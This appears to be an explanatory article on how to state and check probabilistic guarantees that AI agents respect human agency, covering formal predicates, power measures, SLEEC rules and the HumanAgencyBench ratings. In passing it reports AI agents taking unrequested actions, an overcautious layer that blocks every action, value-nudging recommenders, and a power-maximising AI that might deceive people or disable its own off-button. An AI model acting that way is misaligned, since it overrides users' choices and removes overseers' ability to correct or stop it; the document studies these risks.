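# Probabilistic Guarantees for Ethical Requirements on AI Agents

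## What a probability on an ethical statement consists of

A probabilistic guarantee for an ethical requirement states that an AI agent will meet a moral condition with at least a given probability. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that can take actions, such as paying invoices or deleting files, as well as answer questions. The moral conditions might concern privacy, honesty, or respect for human agency, which is very roughly people's power to decide what happens in their own affairs. Language models generate text partly at random and the world they act in is unpredictable, so usually no one can show that an agent will never violate a condition. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "guarantee" to mean a bound on the probability that a condition holds,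 which is weaker than a proof.

Nobody could check the statement "human agency is preserved with probability 0.99", although it looks like such a bound. Consider a personal agent that handles someone's bills, bookings and letters and takes 20 consequential actions a day, or about 7,300 a year. If the 0.99 applies to each action, the user should expect about 73 breaches a year. If it applies to each day, the user should expect three or four days with a breach. If it applies to a whole year, 99 users in 100 should have no breach that year. The makers may also have meant only that they are 99% confident the agent is broadly acceptable.

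A probability described in words has the same problem as one given as a number. OpenAI reported in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that, in tests on coding tasks, the model was more inclined than its predecessor to take or attempt actions the user had not asked for, "though absolute rates remain low". The word "low" alone does little to help someone decide whether to give an agent their bank login.

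Anyone who states a probability on an ethical statement must first specify the predicate, the unit, the horizon, the distribution of users and situations, and the confidence level.

### The predicate

A predicate is a test that returns true or false for a given state or record of behaviour. The predicate for the personal agent is that it carries out a consequential action only if the user has approved it, or if the agent told the user about it at least 24 hours earlier and the user has not cancelled it. An action is consequential if it spends money, makes a commitment or goes out in the user's name. Because the 24 hours run before the action takes effect, the predicate can be checked against the log at the moment the agent acts.

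That is much narrower than "agency", since a user who taps "approve" twenty times a day without reading satisfies it. It is also still vague in places. It doesn't settle whether "yes, sort it out" approves a particular payment, or whether a notice counts if it went to someone in hospital. People settle such questions as they arise, but a program can't. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives the example of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left promptly, but without cutting in on anyone. Learner drivers spend much of their training on what that means in particular cases.

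Using a language model for the translation doesn't yet solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the whole field. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of the models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though a single benchmark is limited evidence and the figures may well change. If the translation is wrong, every later step can be carried out correctly but on the wrong rule.

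Even a well-written predicate can be evaluated incorrectly. A classifier that decides whether an e-mail amounts to approval will sometimes report approval where there was none. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) accounts for such errors by computing an upper limit on the probability of a violation from the failure rates of the individual detectors, without assuming that they fail independently. Two detectors that each miss 1% of cases will both miss the same case one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but up to one time in 100 if the same odd phrasing causes both to fail.

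### Unit and horizon

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider several definitions of "ε-safe", where ε (epsilon) is a small number. Under the simplest, an agent is ε-safe if the number of dangerous requests it makes in a run is at most ε times its total number of requests, rounded up. They consider this definition close to useless. An agent that is certain to make exactly one dangerous request in every long run would still be rated almost perfectly safe. For the personal agent, with ε at 0.01 and 140 actions in a week, the definition would allow two unauthorised actions per user every week.

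They prefer, at least for accidents, a hazard rate: the chance of a first dangerous request at step *t*, given that none has happened before *t*. This is how engineers treat the failure of a pump. It is a limit per step, though, and a limit per step is a different promise from a limit on the whole run. Small chances add up over time, for one thing. There is also a less obvious gap, which an example in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) brings out. The example concerns a shield, which is software that blocks an agent's riskier actions. With figures in place of its symbols, it goes like this:

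- The agent can choose action *b*, which leads to disaster with probability 0.01 and otherwise to lasting safety.
- Or it can choose action *a*, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to the start.
- The shield allows any action that keeps at least 90% of the best available chance of staying safe. It allows *a*, since after a harmless *a* the agent could still choose *b*, and 0.9 × 0.99 is exactly 90% of 0.99.

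But the shield checks each decision separately. An agent that chooses *a* 99 times in 100 ends in disaster about 91% of the time, even though every choice passed the check.

For a requirement like the personal agent's, the natural unit is a whole trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions. A bound on trajectories needs a length, called the horizon. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the guarantee as a probability of at least *p* that every hard rule holds at every step from 0 to *T*, the length of a session, given that the starting conditions hold. Bhardwaj suggests a *p* of 0.99 or more where safety is critical, and thinks 0.90 may be enough for an agent that only advises. A *T* of one session would suit a customer-service bot, but the personal agent has no natural end of session, so its makers would have to choose a week, a year or the life of the product.

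### The distribution, and how far to trust the estimate

A probability over trajectories also depends on how they are drawn, including which users, bills and letters from strangers the agent encounters. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) attaches the distribution to the contract rather than to the supplier's system. The customer specifies how the uncontrolled inputs will behave, and the supplier then promises that, say, 90% of runs under those inputs will satisfy the contract. This order seems right, because if the supplier could choose the distribution afterwards, almost any agent would pass.

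Franco and Gershenson also give a definition of this kind. An agent is (ε, *h*)-safe if the inputs that lead it to a dangerous request within *h* steps have a total probability below ε. They point out that this doesn't help against someone who deliberately looks for those inputs. The personal agent reads letters, so anyone who can send one can put text in front of it. One of their alternatives drops the distribution and measures the effort needed to construct a dangerous input. They find that each of their candidates either takes a great deal of computation or is easy to cheat, and they prove nothing about any of them. That verdict seems too harsh for a bound on accidents among ordinary users, but about right for one that must hold against attackers.

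The distribution imposes two other limits. First, an overall probability of 0.99 is an average. It could mean that every user faces a 1% risk, or that the agent constantly breaches the requirement for the one user in a hundred who writes in a dialect it misreads. Second, the probability applies to one version of the agent in one range of conditions. According to Bensalem and colleagues, operating outside the certified range voids the guarantees that depend on it, and changing the underlying model requires estimating the probabilities again from fresh runs.

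The last item, the confidence level, is needed because the true probability is unknown and has to be estimated from finite evidence. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), on robots and vehicles, distinguishes two sources of error: using a wrong model of the operating conditions, and approximating an average with a finite sample. More tests reduce the sampling error but not the modeling error, and a confidence level in the ordinary statistical sense covers only the sampling error.

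### The whole statement

Put together, the guarantee reads:

$$P_{\tau \sim D}\big(\varphi(s_t) \text{ is true for all } t = 0, 1, \dots, T\big) \ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon, \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\delta$$

- τ (tau) is a trajectory, and *D* is the distribution it comes from: a user, a stretch of that user's life, and the agent's own random choices.
- *s_t* is the state at step *t*. For the personal agent the state has to include the log of approvals and notices, or the predicate would have nothing to look at.
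- φ (phi) is the predicate.
- *T* is the horizon, counted in the chosen unit.
- ε is the permitted probability that a trajectory contains at least one violation.
- δ (delta) is the permitted probability that the testing procedure yields a false bound.

With *T* at 140 actions, ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, the claim about the personal agent is that, for a user and a week drawn from *D*, the agent has at least a 99% chance of taking no unauthorised action all week, and that the method behind this claim goes wrong at most one time in twenty. Unlike the statement about human agency, this claim can turn out to be false.

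The meanings of ε and δ are not standard, which has already led specialists to make mistakes and could also mislead a buyer comparing two agents. In *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor that estimates the chance of an unsafe outcome, δ has the meaning above, but ε is the error of the estimate: the estimated probability lies within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. An ε of 0.01 there does not limit how often violations may occur. In Bhardwaj's contracts, δ is the tolerated shortfall on the soft rules (professional tone, for instance), so a δ of 0.1 lets a tenth of them fail at any given step. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes the δ of the same framework as a ceiling on behavioural drift, and Bensalem and colleagues misread it as a confidence level.

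### Satisfaction, confidence and stated certainty

Behind the muddle over letters lies a muddle over three quantities that can all appear as "99%".

The satisfaction probability is the share of trajectories, under *D*, on which the requirement holds. It is a property of the agent and its surroundings, whether or not anyone has measured it. The confidence level is how often the measurement procedure yields a correct bound. *AgentAssay* keeps the two separate by giving a pass only when the lower confidence limit on the pass rate clears the threshold. Suppose the personal agent completes 99 of 100 independent test weeks without a breach. The observed rate is 0.99, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 0.95, so the agent does not pass at a threshold of 0.99.

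A model's stated certainty is different from the probability that it satisfies an ethical rule. The personal agent may output "I am 99% sure the user would want this booked", but that sentence is itself an output of the system under test. It becomes evidence only after somebody has compared many such statements with what users wanted, and even then it is evidence about users' wishes. The rule requires approval, so if the agent books without asking, the predicate is false even if the agent correctly predicted that the user would approve. Stated certainty can be part of the predicate, as in one of Bhardwaj's examples of a soft rule, which requires the agent's confidence scores to stay above a threshold. The probability that the agent satisfies that rule is still separate from the scores themselves.

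### Why "preserved" is a safety property

Computer scientists sort requirements on programs into two kinds, and the formula above suits only one of them. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) calls a requirement that something will not happen a safety property, and a requirement that something must happen a liveness property. ("Safety" is a technical term here, with no special link to danger.) Lamport's example is a buffer that holds at most *b* messages. The condition that the number of messages is between 0 and *b* is an invariant, meaning that it is true at every moment of the program's execution.

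Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. A requirement is a safety property if every execution that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation could meet it. It is a liveness property if every partial execution can still be continued in a way that meets it. The paper also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

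Under the personal agent's rule, "Human agency is preserved" is a safety property. Once the agent has posted a letter that its user never saw, that week contains an unauthorised letter, whatever the agent does later. "The user eventually regains control" is a liveness property, and no finite log can refute it, since control might return tomorrow. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's test. The same test classifies Bhardwaj's soft rules, which the agent may break if it recovers within *k* steps, as safety properties, although Bhardwaj calls them "bounded liveness". If step *k* passes without recovery, a finite log shows the breach. The classification matters in practice because testers can count breaches that show up in a finite log.

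The classification has two drawbacks. First, Alpern and Schneider require the bad thing to happen at an identifiable point. A person who gradually stops making decisions because the agent makes them so well loses something, but not on any particular day, so a predicate can capture the loss only if someone sets a threshold. Second, an agent that does nothing satisfies the rule. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an overcautious layer in their own architecture could block every action and still be certified. The specification therefore needs a separate requirement that the agent pay the bills.

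### Where the form comes from, and what can support it

The formula combines three lines of work. In the 1970s, computer scientists began using temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", to reason about programs that run without end. Later versions such as PCTL attach probabilities to its statements. Meanwhile, operations researchers had begun to solve planning problems under chance constraints, which allow a plan to break a limit as long as it does so rarely. The formula's ethical content comes from machine ethics, the attempt to make machines follow moral rules. Abeywickrama and colleagues, for example, want social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural norms written into the design of autonomous systems from the start.

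The evidence for a particular probability can come from several sources. Formal definitions and written rules determine what counts as a violation, and human or model raters judge the cases the wording doesn't cover. An analyst can calculate the satisfaction probability from a mathematical model of the agent, or a designer can build the limit into the way the agent chooses its actions; both results are only as accurate as the model. Testers can run the agent a finite number of times and compute a bound from the results. Experimenters can enforce written rules on agents as they act and count the violations that still occur. Records of real use are the only evidence drawn from the actual *D*, but they don't exist until the agent is already handling people's bills.

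## Defining human agency with formulas and written rules

The personal agent's approval rule covers only one part of agency, and nobody has yet justified the choice of that part. Some researchers who want a better-grounded definition are looking for a general quantity that would measure a person's agency in any situation, while others write a list of rules for one machine in one setting, with help from the people the machine will affect.

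### Empowerment

The best-known general quantity is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It treats a person's situation as a communication channel: an action goes in at one end and a later state of the world comes out at the other. The capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information it can carry. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines empowerment as the capacity between someone's actions and what their senses pick up afterwards:

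$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

*A* is the action, or sequence of actions, and *S′* is the later state. *I(A; S′)* is their mutual information, the number of bits an observer would learn about the action by seeing only the later state. The maximum is over every possible way *p(a)* of choosing actions, so the result measures what the person could do, regardless of what they actually do. Their empowerment is zero if everything they try leads to the same state. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes they can bring about.

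Suppose the user's tenancy is up for renewal, and the user can renew for one year, renew for two, ask for a lower rent or give notice. These four distinguishable outcomes give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The agent then writes to the landlord that the user is happy to stay at the current rent. Only the two renewals remain, so the measure falls to 1 bit, as one would hope. Next, the agent offers four more wordings for the one-year acceptance letter. Each puts a different letter in the landlord's file, so there are now six reachable outcomes and the measure rises to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. This is higher than at the start, even though the user can no longer ask for a lower rent or give notice.

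The fault is general. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two assistants for a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The first assistant blocks every route to a goal but gives the person seven useless switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are eight choices per step and 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. The second assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. The person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 outcomes and about 3.70 bits. An assistant built to maximise empowerment would therefore block the goals and provide the switches. The gap in bits grows without limit as switches and steps are added.

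The obvious fix, leaving switches and wordings out of the count, requires someone to decide what matters to the user, which a general quantity was supposed to make unnecessary. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) leaves such details out with a "sensor", a matrix that selects which parts of the future state to count, and someone has to choose that matrix.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

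Another family of measures brings that decision into the open by asking for a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, introduced one such measure, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised it. For one person, the 2026 version is:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended and } s \notin g \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

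- *g* is a goal, represented as the set of states in which it counts as attained.
- *C_g(s)* is roughly the chance that the person would reach *g* from state *s* if they pursued it.
- γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, discounts goals that take longer. With γ at 0.99 per day, a goal that is certain to be reached in 30 days counts for about 0.74.
- ζ (zeta), which must be above 1, rewards reliability.
- *I(s)* is the person's power in bits. Someone who can have any one of *k* goals for certain, without delay, has log₂ *k* bits.

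With the four tenancy outcomes as the goals, the user's power falls from 2 bits to 1 after the agent's letter, and adding alternative wordings does not restore it. If a designer had listed every wording as a goal, the result would again be 2.58 bits. The result depends on which goals the designer lists, but others can inspect that list.

Listing goals also fixes a problem that information measures have even when every option matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a two-goal interface that delivers what the person wants 90% of the time, and a copy with swapped outputs that delivers the other option 90% of the time. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal from either one. Only a measure that checks whether the person attained their goal can distinguish the two. The measures also don't agree well in ordinary cases. In 1,000 random environments where every outcome counted as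 a goal, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked states by empowerment and by a bound that rises with goal-attainment power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Heitzig and Potham derive the shape of the formula from axioms, for example that adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. The axioms don't fix the size of ζ, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, each over two further outcomes, gives 0 bits, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. That seems reasonable. It seems less reasonable that power also rises when probability shifts from a harder goal to an easier one. Two goals at 50% each give −1 bit, and the same two at 90% and 10% give about −0.29. An agent could therefore increase the user's measured power by neglecting their rent dispute and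 making very sure that the parcels arrive.

People can make little use of an option they don't know about, so any such measure also needs assumptions about what the person knows. In the 2025 version, the AI neither knows nor guesses the person's actual goal. It models the person as acting partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, with fixed beliefs about how other people behave. The modelled person is also wary, and plans for whichever AI action would hurt their goal most among those it has not publicly ruled out. The formula then computes how often such a person succeeds under the AI's real policy. A working cancel button that the user doesn't trust may therefore add little power, and the agent can add more by binding itself to honour the button. The 2026 version instead accepts any model of how people act given their goals. This is more flexible, but a wrong model of the user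 now gives a wrong figure for their power.

Heitzig and Potham's assumptions about human error lead to different AI behaviour than maximising empowerment would. If the AI must decide how many options to show, they find that the best number is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves their goal. This is about six when β and ζ are both 2, whereas a system maximising empowerment would keep adding options. In another example, where the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, the AI does best to ask for one confirmation before it acts. The general quantity can therefore lead to something like the personal agent's approval rule, at least in a small model.

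The experimental evidence is limited. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot on the 2025 measure in a small grid where a locked door cut a person off from most of the squares. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. However, the experiment could count every open square as a possible goal, and nobody has a comparable list of possible goals for a person's correspondence.

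*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can also reduce a bystander's empowerment by raising its user's. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual figures *I* into *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*). The sum covers everyone affected, which for the personal agent would include the landlord, and a larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to those with the least power. At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one loses that bit, no gain for the other can make up for the loss.

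### When the agent changes what people want

All these measures hold the list of possible goals fixed while the agent works. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, are more worried about an AI that does everything its user wants and gradually changes what the user wants. They define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being, so an action preserves agency if it leaves those options in place. Each goal gets a score *f*, which combines its value for long-term well-being with the person's ability to attain it, and agency at time *t* is the sum of the scores. A plain sum would let a big gain on one goal cover the complete loss of another. They therefore score an action *a* by a weighted sum of what it leaves:

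$$K'(F_t, a) = \sum_i U_i(a)\, f(g_{i,t+1})$$

*F_t* is the current sum, and *U_i* is 1 if the score of goal *i* has not fallen and a penalty weight if it has.

As written, the penalty has no effect when a goal is lost completely, the case it was meant for, because it multiplies the goal's remaining value, which is then zero. If an action raises one goal from 5 to 20 and lowers another from 5 to 0, the sum is 20 whatever the weight. Subtracting a multiple of the loss would fix this. A deeper problem is that only goals that promote well-being count. Because people misjudge which goals do, Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more and more of the evaluating. But an AI that decides which of a person's goals deserve protection is poorly suited to protecting that person's agency.

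Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the worry with simple simulations. A simulated person repeatedly chose among four actions that were equally good on average. When the value the person placed on each action drifted at random, the person kept using most of the options over 10,000 steps. The experimenters then added an AI that recommended whatever it estimated the person valued most and nudged that value by one two-hundredth of the size of the random drift. The person ended up choosing a single action almost all the time. This is partly because random pushes mostly cancel, so 10,000 pushes of size 1 typically move a value about 100 from where it began, while 10,000 pushes of 0.005 in one direction add up to 50. An AI that knew only the person's starting values narrowed the choice more slowly. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value kept the options open, a result they call trivial.

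The simulation assumes that recommendations push people steadily in one direction, but it can't show whether this happens with real people. Even so, a user who reads every request could satisfy the approval rule and still have little agency left, if they have come to want only what the agent suggests.

### Turning a quantity into a predicate

A measure in bits becomes a predicate once someone sets a cut-off. For the personal agent, φ could be defined as true whenever the user's power over the tenancy is at least 1.5 bits. Three goals that the user can certainly reach give 1.58 bits and two give 1 bit, so φ becomes false when the agent writes to the landlord and reduces the number from three to two.

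The 1.5-bit threshold is mathematically arbitrary, and whether the predicate is true can also depend on parameters that few users would ever see. Suppose the user can reach each of the four outcomes with probability 0.8. With ζ at 1.2, their power is about 1.61 bits and the predicate is true, but with ζ at 2, their power is about 1.36 bits and the predicate is false. Both values of ζ satisfy Heitzig and Potham's axioms.

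A relative cut-off avoids the need to choose a number of bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest, as one use of their long-term measure, a constraint that human power must not fall below its starting value. They warn that this may be impossible to satisfy. Deadlines pass and offers lapse whatever the agent does. The constraint would also protect very little for someone who starts with very little power. The biggest problem is that people use up options by choosing. A user who signs a two-year lease gives up the other three outcomes, and most people would call that exercising agency. The predicate would have to exempt losses that the user chose, so the formula would need a record of what the user approved, which was the starting point of the simple rule.

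### Rules for one setting

Written rules are not meant to measure agency as a whole. The most developed method produces SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Townsend and colleagues devised the way to write these rules, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the full process. Its example is a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot's designers worked out its tasks with users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

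The designers begin by listing what the robot can sense and do. A group that should include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users then identifies the principles at stake, such as autonomy. For each principle, the group chooses a proxy, or concrete stand-in, and ties it to one of the robot's capabilities. The proxy for autonomy is assent, which the robot detects through speech recognition. The group writes rules only after these steps. If a rule depends on something the robot can't detect, the designers must add a capability or drop the feature that raised the problem. If neither works, Calinescu and colleagues think the project should be cancelled, and they consider that a good outcome.

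Each rule has a trigger, a required response, often a time limit, and exceptions that begin with "unless". One of the home robot's rules requires it to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. A rule can have several exceptions, and the last one that applies takes priority. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), who also enforced such rules on a working robot, give one such rule for a robot that coaches patients through exercises. When the patient stops, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are, and if the exercise has caused a physical problem,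 it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In that notation, the personal agent's rule could look like this:

```
RULE A1
IF a consequential action is ready to be carried out
THEN hold the action AND make sure the user has been notified
UNLESS the user was notified at least 24 hours ago
   IN WHICH CASE carry out the action
UNLESS the user has approved the action
   IN WHICH CASE carry out the action
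UNLESS the user has cancelled the action
   IN WHICH CASE drop the action
```

The order of the last two clauses decides what happens when a user approves a booking on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday. The booking is cancelled if the cancellation clause comes last, but would stay approved if the two were swapped. The version above still fails a user who cancels by mistake and then approves again, so "has cancelled" has to mean "has cancelled since last approving". Writing the rule out as clauses makes its authors settle such points, which are easy to overlook in the English sentence.

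### Checking the rules against each other

People with different expertise write the rules, so the rules often clash. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool, which its makers tried out in a preliminary study with eight stakeholders, that translates a set of rules into logic and searches for five kinds of fault. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) defines several of them. Each could arise if the personal agent had more rules than A1:

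| Fault | Meaning | Possible case for the personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a clash with other rules | "Send thank-you letters at once, without showing them to the user" |
| Situational conflict | In some circumstances a clash becomes unavoidable | "Pay every bill by its due date", when a bill arrives that is due tonight and the user doesn't answer |
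| Insufficiency | The rules permit something the group wanted to prevent | A notice sent to a user in hospital starts the 24 hours |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules block something the agent must be able to do | The agent can't ask the bank to freeze a stolen card while the user is asleep |
| Redundancy | Other rules already imply the rule | "Get approval or give a day's notice before any payment over £500" |

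The tool can find insufficiency and over-restrictiveness only if someone has specified what the agent must avoid and what it must still be able to do. For example, it won't flag the problem with the user in hospital unless someone in the group considered that a user might be there.

Within those limits, the checks find faults that matter. Another of the home robot's rules required it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a person falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the smoke rule requires a call by the third minute but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. The group could resolve this conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. The other fault was worse, because an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule meant to protect autonomy would have stopped the robot from calling for help for the people who needed it most. The repaired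 rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to find out, such as asking whether they are all right. Such repairs are easy to lose. When Calinescu and colleagues later describe in prose how the robot would enforce the repaired rule, they say that it blocks the call unless the person assents, which brings the fault back if taken literally.

Consent that changes partway through a task causes a similar problem. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a conflict in a system that monitors patients' vital signs. A patient's new consent settings ruled out outdoor tracking while the system was tracking the patient outdoors. The controller could not stop without breaking the monitoring requirement or continue without breaking the consent rule. The personal agent would face the same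 problem if its user withdrew approval halfway through a booking with several payments.

### Proving that an agent makes the least bad choice

SLEEC authors try to settle such conflicts in advance. In an older approach, the agent ranks its options when the conflict arises, and researchers prove that it ranks them correctly. Dennis, Fisher and two co-authors did this in 2013 for a program that chooses plans for an autonomous vehicle. They proved that the program never carries out a plan it has identified as unethical when an ethical one is available, and that otherwise it picks the least unethical plan.

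In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied the idea to single actions. Their robot moves on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, and at every step two simulated humans each have a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Before acting, the robot simulates each possible move. It keeps the moves that are least bad for the humans, and from those, the ones least bad for itself. Dennis and colleagues tested this selection on all combinations of four kinds of outcome, using a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution. They proved that the robot selects a move it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every other move.

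They then calculated how often the humans fell in. One never did. The other fell in with probability 0.71875.

The proof and the calculation are both correct. The robot always moves first to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which puts the hole between it and the second human. By the time that human is in danger, every move is equally bad. The robot looks only one action ahead, so it ranks moves without considering the position each one leaves it in. So the robot can be proven to choose ethically even though harm occurs in most runs.

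The same distinction applies to the bill due tonight. A personal agent built like the 2013 program would weigh an unapproved payment against a late fee and choose the less bad option. That might well be the right decision, but it would still break rule A1, and the week would count as a violation against a limit of one week in a hundred.

### When the definition replaces the value

A common objection to all such work is that a designer who wants users to run their own lives ends up with an agent that keeps a number high, whether or not that number still reflects the aim. Heitzig and Potham's own analysis partly supports this objection. An AI guided by their measure might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that helps everyone attain more goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive its user of its help.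 Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects, which occur only when they raise total human power, are undesirable. But most people would say that someone deceived in order to make them more effective has lost some agency.

Heitzig and Potham accept that their measure will almost certainly miss important aspects of power, so they want an AI to favour high scores but not to pursue the maximum regardless of the consequences. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their quantities is a safe objective. They suggest estimating one of them from logs to monitor deployed systems, and describe it as a measurement, not a training signal. That seems the best use for such a number, but if it decided whether a product could be sold, a maker whose agent fell just short of 1.5 bits would have an incentive to raise the score by offering more letter wordings.

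In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) defend formal definitions on other grounds. They agree that a formal model of ethics cannot prove that its ethics are correct, but argue that it makes disagreements visible. In their program, respect for autonomy has priority 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. Another institution can reorder the list and see which decisions change. When two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that it cannot decide. This is a strong reply for written rules, because a carer can read the clause about assent and object to it, but a weaker one for a formula whose verdict depends on ζ.

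Drechsler and Plump also make clear that the guarantee does not cover whether actions are labelled correctly. They imagine an assistant that could either steer a user through misleading emotional pressure or set out the facts, make a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. The program correctly prefers the second course, but only because someone has labelled the first as a violation of autonomy. If the label is wrong, the program will choose wrongly without breaking any of its rules. Rule A1 has the same weakness, since someone has to judge whether a message amounts to approval. Benchmarks such as HumanAgencyBench leave that kind of judgment to raters.

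## Judging agency with human and model raters

A rater is a person or a model that reads a record and decides whether it shows a violation. The personal agent needs one whenever rule A1 depends on meaning, for example when the user has replied "yes, sort it out" and the agent is about to pay £400. Other parts of agency, such as whether an assistant steers people's decisions, don't appear in a log as events. People can carefully judge a few hundred records, but not the 1.5 million conversations in one study of real use, so researchers increasingly use language models as raters.

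### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment. It divides a chatbot's support for agency into six behaviours. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate user queries and scored their quality. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the best 2,000, grouped them by similarity and chose 500 that covered the range. They sent these one at a time to 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. Another OpenAI model, o3, rated every response, starting from 10 points and deducting a fixed number of points for each fault on a list, down to a minimum of zero. A model's score for each behaviour is its average rating over the 500 responses, expressed as a percentage.

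| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Largest deduction | Mean score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Wants advice but leaves out a crucial fact | 10, for asking nothing | 24.2% | 0.0% and 81.4% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Weighs an odd personal value against an obvious benefit | 5, for pressing the user to drop the value | 42.1% | 14.5% and 66.9% |
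| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false statement | 10, for treating it as fact | 39.6% | 12.6% and 85.3% |
| Defer important decisions | Begs the assistant to make a major life decision | 8, for making it | 39.2% | 2.1% and 80.5% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance, not the answer | 7, for giving the answer | 33.5% | 8.9% and 62.0% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Treats the assistant as a friend, mentor or similar | 7, for agreeing to the relationship | 33.0% | 9.2% and 93.5% |

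In one of the queries about decisions, someone with early breast cancer asks the assistant to choose between two operations and promises to tell the surgeons its choice. Model responses to such requests typically expressed hesitation but still gave a recommendation.

Averaged over all six behaviours, scores ran from 18.2% for o3-mini to 54.6% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models did not reliably score higher. Anthropic's three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, but its Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. In a later check of nine models from 2026 on 600 of the queries, two Claude models scored above 70% overall and the other seven scored between 31% and 44%.

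The later check also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. All nine models scored higher when asked to support the user's autonomy than when asked to comply directly without caveats. The gap was between 6.5 and 21.1 percentage points overall, and averaged 30.1 points for deferring decisions. For any probability based on such ratings, the distribution *D* therefore has to specify the system prompt.

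### Why a score is not yet a violation rate

A score of 58% for deferring decisions is an average, so it doesn't show how often the model respects the user's decision. The model could be perfect in 58% of its responses and score zero in the rest, or it could lose about four points every time. As with power in bits, a predicate needs a cut-off, but a minimum score works badly here. If a response needs at least 5 points to pass, one that subtly steers the user passes with 6, while one that steers nobody fails with 4 because it omits three statements: that the decision is important, that it belongs to the user, and that the advice has limits. A single fault, such as "makes the decision for the user", would be a better predicate.

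The 500 queries are also not a sample of ordinary use. Sturgeon and colleagues chose them for variety and wrote the instructions to produce queries likely to elicit the fault, so the failure rate could be far higher than among real users.

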